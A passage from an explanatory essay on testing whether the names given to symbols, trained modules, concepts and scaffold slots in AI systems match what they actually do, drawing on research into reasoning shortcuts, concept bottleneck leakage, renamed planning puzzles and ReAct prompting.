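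The reply was less convincing where it relied on the size of the descriptions. Forbus and colleagues counted 88 relations in a Phineas problem and 15 in a Copycat one. *Extending SME to handle large-scale cognitive modeling* (Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) describes how the group has since developed SME to handle larger descriptions. A long description is harder to tailor by accident, but someone who knows the answer can still write one that leads the program to it.

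The critics were also right that what people see in a thing depends on what they compare it with. Forbus and colleagues themselves describe an experiment in which people said that a drawing of an ambiguous creature had three prongs when they compared it with a three-pronged creature, and four when they compared it with a four-pronged one. A description written once, before any comparison, can't change in this way. Forbus and colleagues accept that building descriptions and comparing them have to alternate, as they do in Phineas, but argue that the two can still be studied separately, just as physiologists can study breathing and circulation separately even though each depends on the other.

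Hofstadter also complained that SME has labels like "heat" and "water" but no knowledge of the concepts. He saw this as a case of the ELIZA effect, people's habit of reading understanding into a program's words. Forbus and colleagues called the complaint fair for some of their examples, but added that none of the models in the dispute, including Copycat, had symbols that truly referred to anything outside the program.

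### Ask who wrote the inputs

An auditor can learn from this dispute to check who wrote a program's inputs, and whether they already knew the answer, before crediting the program with an insight. The person who wrote the solar-system description knew Rutherford's analogy and also wrote the description of the atom, so SME's success shows that it can match two prepared descriptions. It isn't evidence that SME could find the analogy in a physics textbook.

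If the input came from another program, the auditor should ask the same about that program's vocabulary. Thomas Evans's ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles from school IQ tests, does fairly well by this standard. According to *The computational modeling of analogy making* (2023), it took a low-level description of each figure and built the high-level description itself.

The auditor can also test for this directly. For SME, they could give ten physics students a list of permitted relations and ask each to describe the atom, without mentioning the solar system. If SME finds the analogy in nine of the ten descriptions, the match depends little on any one author's wording. If SME finds it in only one, most of the insight came from the original author's choice of words.

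The rule applies to the HARMFUL list as well. Suppose the designer, with no intent to mislead, picks as test cases the 5 actions on the list and the 11 that everyone agrees are harmless. Precision is still 80%, but recall rises to 100%, because the designer also forgot to test the four harmful actions missing from the list. The assessor therefore has to choose the actions as well as judge them.

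## Checking that trained parts do what their labels say

In a hand-written program, the person who names a symbol usually also writes the code behind it. In neuro-symbolic systems, which join neural networks to readable rules, a designer writes the rules and names their symbols, but a network learns from examples when to put each symbol in memory. The label is therefore a prediction about what the network will learn. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, 2025) warn that people tend to assume names and meanings match in these systems, because they do in ordinary logic programs.

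### Two bits and a swap

Suppose a designer wants a program that takes two pictures, each of a handwritten 0 or 1, and reports whether the digits differ. A network outputs the symbol ZERO or ONE for each picture. A rule then outputs DIFFERENT if the two symbols differ and SAME if they don't. Labelling every digit by hand would be expensive, so during training the network gets feedback only on whether the final answer was right.

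There are four ways to map the two kinds of picture to the two symbols:

| What the network outputs | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 as ZERO, 1 as ONE | same | different | different | same | 100% |
| 0 as ONE, 1 as ZERO | same | different | different | same | 100% |
| ZERO for both | same | same | same | same | 50% |
| ONE for both | same | same | same | same | 50% |

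If the network swaps the two digits, the program's answers are still always right, because the rule only checks whether two symbols are the same. A one-to-one swap doesn't affect that, as in the renaming test. More pictures won't help, because the table already covers every pair. But if someone asks why the program answered DIFFERENT, its explanation will label the first picture a 1 when the picture shows a 0.

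Marconato and colleagues use the term "reasoning shortcut" for cases where a system gets the right answers and obeys the rules, but its symbols stand for the wrong things.

### Why sums pin the digits down

Now replace the rule with one that adds the two digits. A swapped network would treat two 0s as 1 + 1 and answer 2, so the feedback would count against it. The same argument works for all ten digits. Write α(c) for the digit the network reports when it sees a picture of *c*. To get a pair of equal digits right, it needs

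α(c) + α(c) = 2c, so α(c) = c

The ten equal pairs, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, therefore determine what every digit means, provided the same network reads each picture separately. Equal pairs don't help with the first rule, because two 0s match just as two 1s do.

Without the equal pairs, addition can have shortcuts too. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, trained systems on only three sums: 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4. There are two ways to get all of them right:

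| Picture | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Shortcut | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The shortcut turns the sums into 1 + 0, 1 + 1 and 0 + 4. If somebody later asks for 3 + 3, it will answer 8.

They scored the systems using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The HARMFUL list, with a precision of 80% and a recall of 50%, would have an F1 of 62 out of 100. One system scored 99.5 on the sums and 0.0 on the digits. They then trained it to predict both the sum and the product of each pair. The shortcut fails at products because it turns 0 × 2 into 1 × 1, which changes the answer from 0 to 1. After this training, the system scored 100.0 on the answers and 99.8 on the digits.

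### Counting the shortcuts

The 2023 paper gives a general way to count shortcuts, much as one can count the interpretations that hand-written axioms allow. Let *g* be a true combination of concepts, such as the digits (0, 2), and let α(g) be the combination that the network reports. The tester goes through every possible α and keeps those for which

rule(α(g)) = rule(g) for every combination g in the training data

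The intended reading always fits the training data. Any other reading that fits is a shortcut, and more training on the same data does not push the network away from it. The number of readings that fit is 1 for addition with all the equal pairs, 2 for the two bits, and 2 for the three sums. This count assumes that each picture determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the answer.

The paper also works through a harder case, in which the training data has only eight different sums, four of even digits and four of odd ones. The even sums are 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. Once the network has chosen what to call a 6, the sums fix the other even digits, and only the values from 1 to 6 keep them all between 0 and 9. The odd digits also have six solutions, which makes 36 in all. (The paper says seven for each half, but its own equations have six.)

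Telling the network the right value for 4 and for 9 leaves only the intended solution. Marconato and colleagues tried this with three kinds of system:

- DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all the digit pairs that give each answer.
- Semantic Loss penalises a network during training when its outputs break the rule.
- Logic Tensor Networks score how nearly the outputs satisfy the rule.

Each cell below gives the F1 for the sums and then for the digits:

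| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Sums, and labels for 4 and 9 | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| The same with two more remedies | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

One remedy rewards the network for using all ten digits about equally often. The other makes it redraw the picture from the digit it reported. The labels for 4 and 9 should have been enough in principle, but on their own they hardly helped. The count covers only networks that satisfy both the sums and the labels, and in practice training can produce a network that doesn't. Semantic Loss has another problem, because in this version a separate neural layer produces the answer and can make up for wrong digits.

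Shortcuts are far more common when one network looks at all the pictures at once, because it can then confuse whole combinations. Suppose the pictures show three bits and a rule reports whether the number of 1s is odd. Four combinations have an odd number of 1s and four have an even number. For each combination, the network can report any of the four that give the same answer, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 readings always produce the right answer. If one network reads each bit separately, only the intended reading does, since swapping 0 and 1 turns 000 into 111 and changes the answer.

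The experiments support this. The researchers trained systems on every possible combination until they had 30 near-perfect models of each kind. When one network processed all the inputs together, every model learned a shortcut on the three-bit task, and between 83% and 100% of models, depending on the system, learned one when adding two digits. When a network processed each input separately, no model learned a shortcut.

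### Red lights and pedestrians

The driving dataset BDD-OIA contains real road scenes that people have labelled with the actions open to the driver, such as stopping or turning left, and with 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as a red light or a person. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on about 16,000 of these images, using rules that link the concepts to the actions. DeepProbLog can't output an action that breaks the rules. For a network that predicts all the concepts together, the number of ways to read the concepts that would get every action right has about 900 digits.

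When the system was trained with feedback only on its actions, it scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. For some actions, it gave the same set of concepts whatever was in the scene. When it also learned from the concept labels, its concept score rose to 60.5 and its action score fell to 68.2. So the system made slightly better driving decisions when its stated reasons were worse.

The paper describes a car with a rule to stop for a red light or a pedestrian. The car's network reports RED-LIGHT for both, so the car still stops whenever it should. Then somebody reuses the network in an ambulance with a new rule that it may ignore red lights, and in an emergency the ambulance drives at pedestrians. A formal proof that the car always stops for PEDESTRIAN wouldn't have caught this, because, like the proof about the HARMFUL list, it is only about the symbol.

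Marconato and colleagues point out in their survey that shortcuts don't harm a user who only wants accurate answers that obey the rules, provided that the data and the rules stay the same. The harm comes when somebody reuses the concepts or relies on them as an explanation, and anyone who claims that a system is transparent is relying on them as an explanation.

### Newer tests and remedies

Researchers have made more progress on predicting shortcuts than on preventing them. *RSBench*, a set of test tasks from 2024, includes formal procedures for checking whether a task allows shortcuts, according to *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026). The survey describes a partial check that tests whether swapping two values ever turns one successful reading into another. The two-bit rule fails this check, but passing it doesn't rule out shortcuts. The three-sum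 task has no such swap and still allows the shortcut that answers 8 for 3 + 3.

Several remedies change how the rules connect to the network. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) put the rules and constraints in a single matrix and concluded that this kind of design choice is critical for reducing shortcuts. Supervising the concepts directly is more dependable, but someone has to label them. The survey, revised in 2026, still lists finding effective remedies that don't require extensive labelling as an open problem.

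A tester who can't rule out shortcuts in advance can measure them afterwards. A few hundred images with concept labels are enough to reveal a gap as large as 71.4 versus 39.4. Final accuracy can't replace this check because, as *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) points out, a correct answer doesn't establish that the system interpreted its symbols as the user meant them.

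### Modules called "find" and "filter"

Neural module networks apply the names to steps of a program instead of to concepts. For the sentence "All the dogs are black" and a pair of images, the program is:

```
equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))
```

The program reads like an explanation. It finds the dogs, keeps the black ones, and checks whether there are as many black dogs as dogs. But most of the modules are trained networks, and usually the only feedback they get in training is whether the final "true" or "false" was right.

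Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, measured whether the modules did what their names say. Experts took 536 examples and drew boxes around the objects that each module should pick out. Each module gives every candidate box a probability. The researchers counted a box as correct if the module gave it more than 50% and it overlapped sufficiently with one the experts had drawn. They then calculated F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1:

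| Version | Accuracy | "find" | "filter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible "count" module | 71.2% | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Simpler "count" module | 69.6% | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| The same, after practice on labelled boxes | 69.6% | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| The same, with each module seeing only its own words | 68.7% | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Highest possible score | | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The highest possible score is below 1 because the software that proposes the candidate boxes misses some objects.

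The most accurate version had the worst match between names and behaviour. Its "count" module took the image features as input, so it could do the finding and filtering too. In one example, it correctly counted three objects although "find" had given most of the boxes meaningless probabilities. The simpler "count" module doesn't use those features, so it depends on the outputs of "find" and "filter".

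Even then, "find" could do part of another module's job. A "find" module meant to select llamas selected none of them, presumably because the network's representation of "llamas" also contained traces of a nearby word, "eating", so that the module was in effect searching for llamas that were eating. The researchers fixed this by blanking out the other words.

The extra supervision doesn't seem to be responsible for the 2.5-point loss in accuracy. Accuracy was 69.6% with and without the training on labelled boxes, and the losses came from simplifying "count" and hiding the other words. For questions about written passages, the researchers annotated 215 examples. Supervising the modules on these cut the measure of error in their outputs from 11.2 to 6.5, while the score for answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. The main extra work was getting the labels, which the researchers could take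 from existing datasets for the images.

Modules that matched their names more closely didn't always handle new kinds of problem better. On images, the version whose modules matched their names least tended to do best on unfamiliar programs. On text, supervised modules did much better when trained on questions about maximums and tested on questions about minimums (78.3 against 32.3). Testing performance on new problems therefore can't replace examining the modules.

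The best "find" module still scored only 0.52. Its score also depended heavily on the object, averaging 0.71 for dogs and 0.05 for safety pins, so someone who tried it on a few pictures of dogs would overestimate it.

### Concept bottlenecks that leak

A concept bottleneck model is trained from the start to predict concepts that people have chosen and labelled, such as the colour of a bird's wings. The first part of the model predicts these concepts from an image, and the second part predicts the answer from the concepts alone. In theory, a reader who sees the predicted concepts sees everything the answer depends on.

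The first part usually outputs probabilities, and their exact values can carry extra information. Suppose a model has to distinguish crows from ravens and has one concept, BLACK. Both birds are black, so the concept shouldn't help. But the first part might output 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for ravens because it has also picked up on beak shape. The second part can then learn to treat 0.97 as "raven" and classify every bird correctly. Someone reading the first part's output would see only that both birds are almost certainly black.

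*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this leakage as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here *y* is the answer, *c* is the true value of the concept, and *ĉ* is the value the model predicts. H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, in bits. If half the black birds are crows, knowing that a bird is black leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it is a crow. If the decimals of *ĉ* also show whether it is a crow, no uncertainty remains, so the leakage is 1 bit.

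Leakage also makes corrections unsafe. If a birdwatcher corrects a score for a crow from 0.91 to 1.00, the model may then classify the crow as a raven.

Two groups described the problem in 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues and Mahinpei and colleagues. Whether it arises depends partly on how designers train the second part. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) lists three methods:

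| Method | What the second part learns from |
|---|---|
| Independent | The true concept values |
| Sequential | The first part's predictions, once the first part has finished training |
| Joint | The first part's predictions, while both parts train together |

Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage in the sequential method. With joint training, the first part can even learn to put useful hints in the decimals, because its training depends on the final answer. With independent training, the second part is trained only on 0s and 1s, so it never learns to interpret a value like 0.97.

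*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that some leakage remains even when the predictions are rounded to 0 or 1. In the joint method, for example, the first part could label crows as not black.

Some later designs leak more than the original. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four of them on two leakage scores, training each design once. The first score is how much more information a predicted concept gives about the answer than its true value would. The second is how much more information two predicted concepts give about each other than their true values would.

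| Design | Leakage about the answer | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck (CBM) | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

Concept embedding models are meant to avoid a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that they may be even less interpretable than the standard kind. Their leakage here is nearly twice as high, which is consistent with that argument, though one run is weak evidence. ECBM has the lowest leakage because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. The concepts therefore don't need to carry hints about the answer, and a person reading them learns little about how the model reached it.

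Other models use the concepts but let some information bypass them. In the comparison on the driving data, a model by Sawada and Nakamura had the best concept score, 62.1, and scored 70.8 on actions. But it also learns unnamed concepts and uses both kinds to choose an action, so even if its named concepts are accurate, they may not be the reason the car stopped.

A tester can check for both problems by changing the concept values and seeing how the answer changes. If accuracy falls when the tester replaces the predicted values with the true ones, some of the original accuracy probably came from leakage, though accuracy may also fall because the second part wasn't trained on whole numbers. If the tester sets RED-LIGHT to its opposite and the car's decision never changes, the label isn't faithful, meaning it doesn't match what caused the behaviour.

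### Labels written after training

Researchers also label features they find in a trained network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), people can interpret a feature from the text that activates it most strongly or from the words it makes the model more likely to produce. A label such as "threats of violence" is a wishful mnemonic until somebody tests it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which one language model writes a one-sentence description of a feature, and a different model uses only that description to predict whether the feature will be active in a new passage. The score is the chance that a passage where the feature is active gets a higher rating than one where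 it isn't, so guessing scores 0.5. A harder version uses passages that activate a similar feature, which should expose the label "threats of violence" if the feature responds only to threats in film scripts. Even a perfect score would show only that the label predicts when the feature is active, not what the model does with it.

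## Renaming tests on programs built around language models

A scaffold is an ordinary program that calls a language model repeatedly and keeps the results in named slots. The label BLACK in a concept bottleneck is there for people, and the network never processes the word. A language model does process the names in a scaffold, because the program sends them to it as part of the text, so a name can affect the program as well as its reader. Here is an invented scaffold that plans journeys:

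```
1.  GOAL   = what the user typed
2.  MEMORY = ""
3.  PLAN   = model("GOAL: " + GOAL + " MEMORY: " + MEMORY + " Write a PLAN.")
4.  CRITIC = model("You are the CRITIC. List faults or write OK: " + PLAN)
5.  IF CRITIC is "OK", go to line 8
6.  MEMORY = MEMORY + CRITIC
7.  IF there have been fewer than 3 plans, go to line 3
8.  carry out PLAN
```

The instruction model(...) sends the text in brackets to a language model and returns whatever the model writes. Suppose the user types "Get me to Leeds by 10:00 for under £60", and the model writes a plan with a train that arrives at 10:20. The call on line 4 might return "This train arrives too late". The program adds that to MEMORY and asks for another plan, and the new plan has an earlier train. A reader of the log sees a goal, a plan, a criticism and a better plan, which looks a lot like a person thinking a problem over.

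A tester can read all eight lines and find behavior that the slot names don't suggest. Line 7 allows three plans, and line 8 then carries out the last one even if the final criticism was that the train doesn't exist. Line 5 looks for the exact text "OK", so if the model writes "OK, looks good", the program treats that as a fault and tries again. But reading the code can't show what the model will write on lines 3 and 4, which largely determines what the program does.

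### Why people offer scaffolds as legible

In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) borrowed a vocabulary for programs built around language models from older symbolic systems. Their main example is Soar, a cognitive architecture (a program that imitates the organisation of human thinking). Soar has separate long-term memories for rules, facts and past events, and a working memory for its current circumstances. In each cycle it proposes actions, ranks them and carries out the best one. Sumers and colleagues suggest describing language-model programs in the same way, by what they store, what actions they can take and how they decide.

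They also compare a language model to a set of production rules. A classical rule rewrites one string of symbols as another. A language model takes a prompt X and adds a continuation, but it has many possible continuations and draws one at random:

X → X Yᵢ with probability P(Yᵢ | X)

In this notation, a program that criticises its own answers goes from a question Q to Q A, then to Q A C, then to Q A C A, where A is an answer and C a criticism. C is more text added to the end of the string, and only the wording of the prompt makes it a criticism. Sumers and colleagues contrast the "discrete and human-legible rules" of production systems with the billions of uninterpretable parameters in a language model, so the outline of their framework is readable but the model inside it is not.

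Conjecture, a London AI safety company, makes a stronger claim in its February 2023 proposal *Cognitive Emulation*, which recommends building systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". The company calls computation that nobody understands "Magic", and wants developers to use as little of it as possible and keep track of where it is. Its model is the programming language Rust, where programmers must mark code that might access memory unsafely with the word "unsafe". In *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), the company promises systems that "show you how they work, in language you can read and follow".

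Besides relying on names, Conjecture wants developers to use language models sparingly, train them for specific, predictable tasks and keep a person involved. Those measures could make a system easier to predict even if every slot had a meaningless name. The promise about language is harder to keep, because language models easily produce readable language whether or not it describes how the system works.

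Conjecture's later plan, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and a Humanist Future of AI* (December 2024), makes cognitive emulation the last of five phases. An earlier phase is a programming language, CTAC, that mixes ordinary code with calls to a language model. Conjecture suggests that such a language might have a keyword "reflect", with which a system would look at the log of its recent run and write down its thoughts about it. This is rather like McDermott's "contexts" in Conniver. The keyword would call a model with the log in the prompt, but a programmer could easily believe that it made the system reflect.

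"Reflection" doesn't have a settled technical meaning either. In *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 36 older architectures that keep records of their own processing and found little shared terminology. They quote an earlier complaint that authors use "introspection" and "reflection" for the same concept, and "metareasoning" for both a process and an object. So two scaffolds that both have a REFLECTION slot may have very little in common.

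### The same name in the code and in the prompt

Most names in the journey scaffold occur both inside and outside quotation marks. Outside them, PLAN is a variable. If a tester changes only the variable to G31, the program sends the model exactly the same text as before, so the proof that renaming changes nothing still applies. No proof covers renaming the quoted "PLAN", because that changes the text the model receives.

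Conjecture's roadmap has a one-line program that shows the difference:

```
selected_animal = $do("give me a random fluffy mammal")
```

Renaming selected_animal to G12 has no effect if the language doesn't pass variable names to the model. Changing "fluffy" to "bald" would probably produce a different animal. The name selected_animal is also slightly wishful, because the variable holds whatever text the model returned, which could be "Sure! How about an alpaca?" or a refusal.

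To test the names in the prompt, the tester changes only those and runs both versions on many tasks, since the model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose the scaffold succeeds on 70 of 100 tasks with English names and on 60 of another 100 with gensyms. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.067

so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −3 to +23 percentage points. With 400 tasks in each group and the same success rates, the range narrows to between 3 and 17. Comparing the two versions on the same tasks usually narrows it further.

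The tester also has to choose the replacement names. A gensym such as G27 removes the hint that the English word gave the model. A misleading word, such as ADMIRER for CRITIC, adds a false hint, so it is a harsher test. The user's words stay in English, so a renamed scaffold usually mixes two vocabularies. *EvoPlan* (2026), a paper on robot planning, includes a test in which the rules use the renamed terms but the goal is in plain words.

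### Four possible results

Renaming a slot shows whether its name matters. To find out whether its content matters, the tester runs the scaffold until the slot is full, replaces the text with something different, such as the text from the same slot on another task, and lets the program continue. There are four combinations:

| | New content changes later steps | New content changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
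| Renaming changes the results | A reader may cite the slot's text as one influence on the outcome. Whether the text does what the name means needs a separate test. | The word works as an instruction to the model, but the text in the slot isn't a reason for anything. |
| Renaming changes nothing | The name is only a label for people. The tester can judge it by reading the code and checking the content, as in an ordinary program. | The slot is decoration, and the designer can delete it. |

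In the top right-hand case, the word CRITIC improves the plans but the text in the CRITIC slot has no effect. This could happen if line 3 also told the model that a CRITIC would check its plan, the model wrote more careful plans as a result, and a bug on line 6 then threw the criticism away.

The top left-hand case is the easiest to misread, because the name and the content both have real effects. Imagine that a tester gives line 4 of the scaffold 40 plans, 20 of them with a planted fault, and runs it under two names:

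| Name in the prompt | Objections to the 20 faulty plans | Objections to the 20 sound plans |
|---|---|---|
| CRITIC | 12 | 12 |
| G27 | 4 | 4 |

The name CRITIC triples the number of objections, and each objection sends the program back for a new plan, so the name changes how the program runs. But it doesn't make the model better at finding faults. Under either name, the model objects to sound plans as often as to faulty ones, so half its objections are mistaken, which is no better than chance.

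In an older program, a wishful mnemonic changes only what people believe about the program. In a scaffold, a name such as "critic" can come partly true, because the model has learned from its training text what critics write. The designer can't tell in advance whether the model will show a critic's skill or only imitate a critic's manner.

### Attack, succumb, feast

The best-known renaming experiments on language models use puzzles about stacking blocks. Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues included a renamed version, Mystery Blocksworld, in *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests. The rules stay the same, but misleading English words replace the names of the actions and conditions:

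```
pick up x:  needs  x clear, x on the table, hand empty   result: holding x
attack x:   needs  province x, planet x, harmony         result: pain x
```

Here is a problem from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). Block b sits on block c, with a and d beside them on the table, and the goal is to get c onto b, or in the mystery version to make "craves c b" true. The solution is:

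| Step | In plain words | In mystery words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take b off c | feast b c |
| 2 | Put b on the table | succumb b |
| 3 | Pick up c | attack c |
| 4 | Put c on b | overcome c b |

Step 3 requires "province c", "planet c" and "harmony" to be true. Step 1 made "province c" true by taking b off c, "planet c" was true from the start, and step 2 restored "harmony" by emptying the hand. Someone who ignores what the words usually mean can solve this with pencil and paper, because the prompt includes every rule.

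For two years, almost no language model could solve block-stacking problems after the names in them were changed. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) summarises results on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best ordinary model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% with the usual names, but no ordinary model reached 5% on the renamed "mystery" version. When the prompt included a translation of the new names back into block-stacking terms, GPT-4's score rose to only 10%.

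They also tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to write out long reasoning before answering, against Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program:

| Names | o1-preview | Average time | Fast Downward | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 97.8% | 40 seconds | 100% | 0.27 seconds |
| Misleading words | 52.8% | 83 seconds | 100% | 0.27 seconds |
| Random strings | 37.3% | 111 seconds | 100% | 0.27 seconds |

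Renaming symbols doesn't affect Fast Downward, which only compares them, but it greatly affected o1-preview. The names may not account for the whole drop from 52.8% to 37.3%, because the random-string problems also used a more formal style of prompt. A follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), found the same pattern in a set of delivery problems, where o1-preview solved 94% with the usual names and 52% with obscured ones.

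In one test, Valmeekam and colleagues changed 100 problems so that no solution existed. With the usual names, o1-preview recognised this in 27% of cases, returned an empty plan in 19%, and wrote a full plan in the other 54%. When random strings replaced the names, it wrote a full plan in 79%. A scaffold with a PLAN slot would have stored each of these full plans there, and a person reading the log would have seen an orderly list of steps that couldn't work.

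### The same test on newer models

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, ran a much harder version, since updated with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from 2026. They wrote 360 new problems in eight areas, including block stacking with up to 477 blocks, and replaced every name with a random string. These are the numbers solved:

| | English names | Random strings | Change |
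|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu (ordinary planner) | 234 | 234 | none |

The gap has shrunk a lot for the strongest models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many problems as one of the best planning programs, even with the names replaced by random strings. It also wrote much longer reasoning on the renamed problems, so success rates alone understate the effect of the names.

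A model may recognise a familiar puzzle under its new names. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it consistently identified four of the eight areas from their structure, such as a puzzle about pushing boxes round a grid. If recognition explained its success, renaming should have hurt it more in the other four. With the new names, it solved 97 problems instead of 104 in the areas it recognised, and 134 instead of 141 in the others. Each model had only one attempt per problem, so differences of a few problems mean little, but recognition doesn't seem to be the main explanation.

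Random strings aren't necessarily the hardest replacement, though. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, gave QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, 300 block puzzles in 15 renamings. It solved 96% with the usual names, but between 5% and 47% in the renamed versions, depending on the words. It did worst when the new words formed a coherent story, such as a court case or a year of gardening, or suggested reversible pairs like opening and closing. Unrelated words lowered its score less. In the one renaming that used random strings, the model recognised the block puzzle and translated the strings back, and its reasoning was much shorter.

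This suggests that, in a scaffold, names that consistently imply the wrong roles are riskier than names that imply none. The usual meanings of GOAL, PLAN, CRITIC and MEMORY fit together closely, so if a designer later changes what the CRITIC slot is for, say to hold the user's complaints, the other names will still steer the model towards the old reading.

Kharlapenko and colleagues also recorded the long lists of numbers that QwQ used internally to represent the action names as it worked on a puzzle. As the reasoning went on, the list for "attack" became more like the lists for the words that stood for picking up a block in other renamings. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens (word-sized pieces of text). When the researchers inserted lists from late in successful attempts into the early part of new ones, accuracy rose, by up to 10 points for some renamings. So the model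 was apparently deriving each word's inferential role from the rules, which helped it solve the puzzle. In the network's early layers, even random noise helped a little, presumably by weakening the words' ordinary meanings.

Weaker models still depend heavily on names. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, 40 block problems with a growing share of the names replaced by meaningless tokens. Success fell from 67.5% with no names replaced to 47.5% with half replaced and 40.0% with all replaced. With only 40 problems, the margin of error at each level is about 15 points either way, so the overall fall is more trustworthy than the steps in between. In *EvoPlan*, the language models that planned directly scored 0% on both misleading words and random strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6% on harder problems, so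 a tester has to repeat the check on the model the scaffold uses, and again whenever that model is replaced.

These experiments rename things in the problem, such as actions, rather than slots in a scaffold. They show that names can affect a model even when the prompt fully defines them. A scaffold's prompt rarely defines slot names such as PLAN or CRITIC at all, so the model can rely only on the words' ordinary meanings.

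### When the name beats the definition, and when nobody follows it

Python lets a programmer swap the names of two built-in functions in a single line:

```
len, print = print, len
```

After this line, print("Leeds") returns 5, the length of the word, and len("Leeds") displays it. In "The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail" (2023), Miceli-Barone and colleagues put swaps like this at the top of real Python functions and tested whether language models preferred a continuation that respected the swap or one that ignored it. The models preferred the one that ignored it, and some became more confident in that wrong choice as they got larger. Given the planning results above, current reasoning models probably do better than those 2023 models. Still, adding a definition to the prompt may not be enough to fix a misleading slot name.

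A year earlier, Webson and Pavlick had found almost the reverse in "Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?" (2022). They trained models on a few examples of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, using more than 30 differently worded prompts. Some prompts described the task properly, some were irrelevant, and some described a different task. The models learned about as fast with many of the irrelevant and misleading prompts as with the good ones. The choice of answer words, such as "yes" and "no", mattered more than the instructions.

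So a designer who gets good results from a sensible instruction can't conclude that the model is following it, because a silly instruction might work just as well. The two studies are compatible because the influence of a name depends on what other information the model has. The models in the second study had training examples to learn the task from, whereas the swapped Python functions went against nearly all the Python the models had processed.

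### Whether anything depends on the THINK step

Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, one of the most widely copied scaffolds, in 2022. The model alternates between writing a thought and choosing an action, and the program adds the result of each action to the prompt. The obvious reading is that each thought explains the next action, and that mixing the two is why the method works.

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested this in "On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models". They used two simulated settings, household chores described in text and an online shop. ReAct's prompt includes a few worked examples that interleave thoughts and actions. The researchers moved the thoughts, changed their subject, and inserted placebo text that contained no guidance on the task. These changes had little effect on success rates, but how closely the worked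 examples resembled the task at hand made a large difference.

The content of the THINK step made almost no difference to the four results, so a reader of the log would have been wrong to credit the thoughts for the method's success. This finding doesn't carry over directly to reasoning models, which are trained to produce long reasoning. QwQ-32B typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a renamed puzzle, and inserting the internal representations from that reasoning into new attempts improved them. That improvement doesn't show whether the text of the reasoning is faithful.

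### Critics, planners and experts

Calling a scaffold's slot CRITIC implies that the model can find faults and that its comments improve the next attempt. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati tested both claims in "GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong" (2023). They asked GPT-4 to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points had the same colour, then had either GPT-4 or a reliable checking program criticise the answer before GPT-4 tried again. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them, and whether the criticism was correct made little difference to later attempts. The improvement over several rounds came mostly from having more attempts, one of which might happen to be right.

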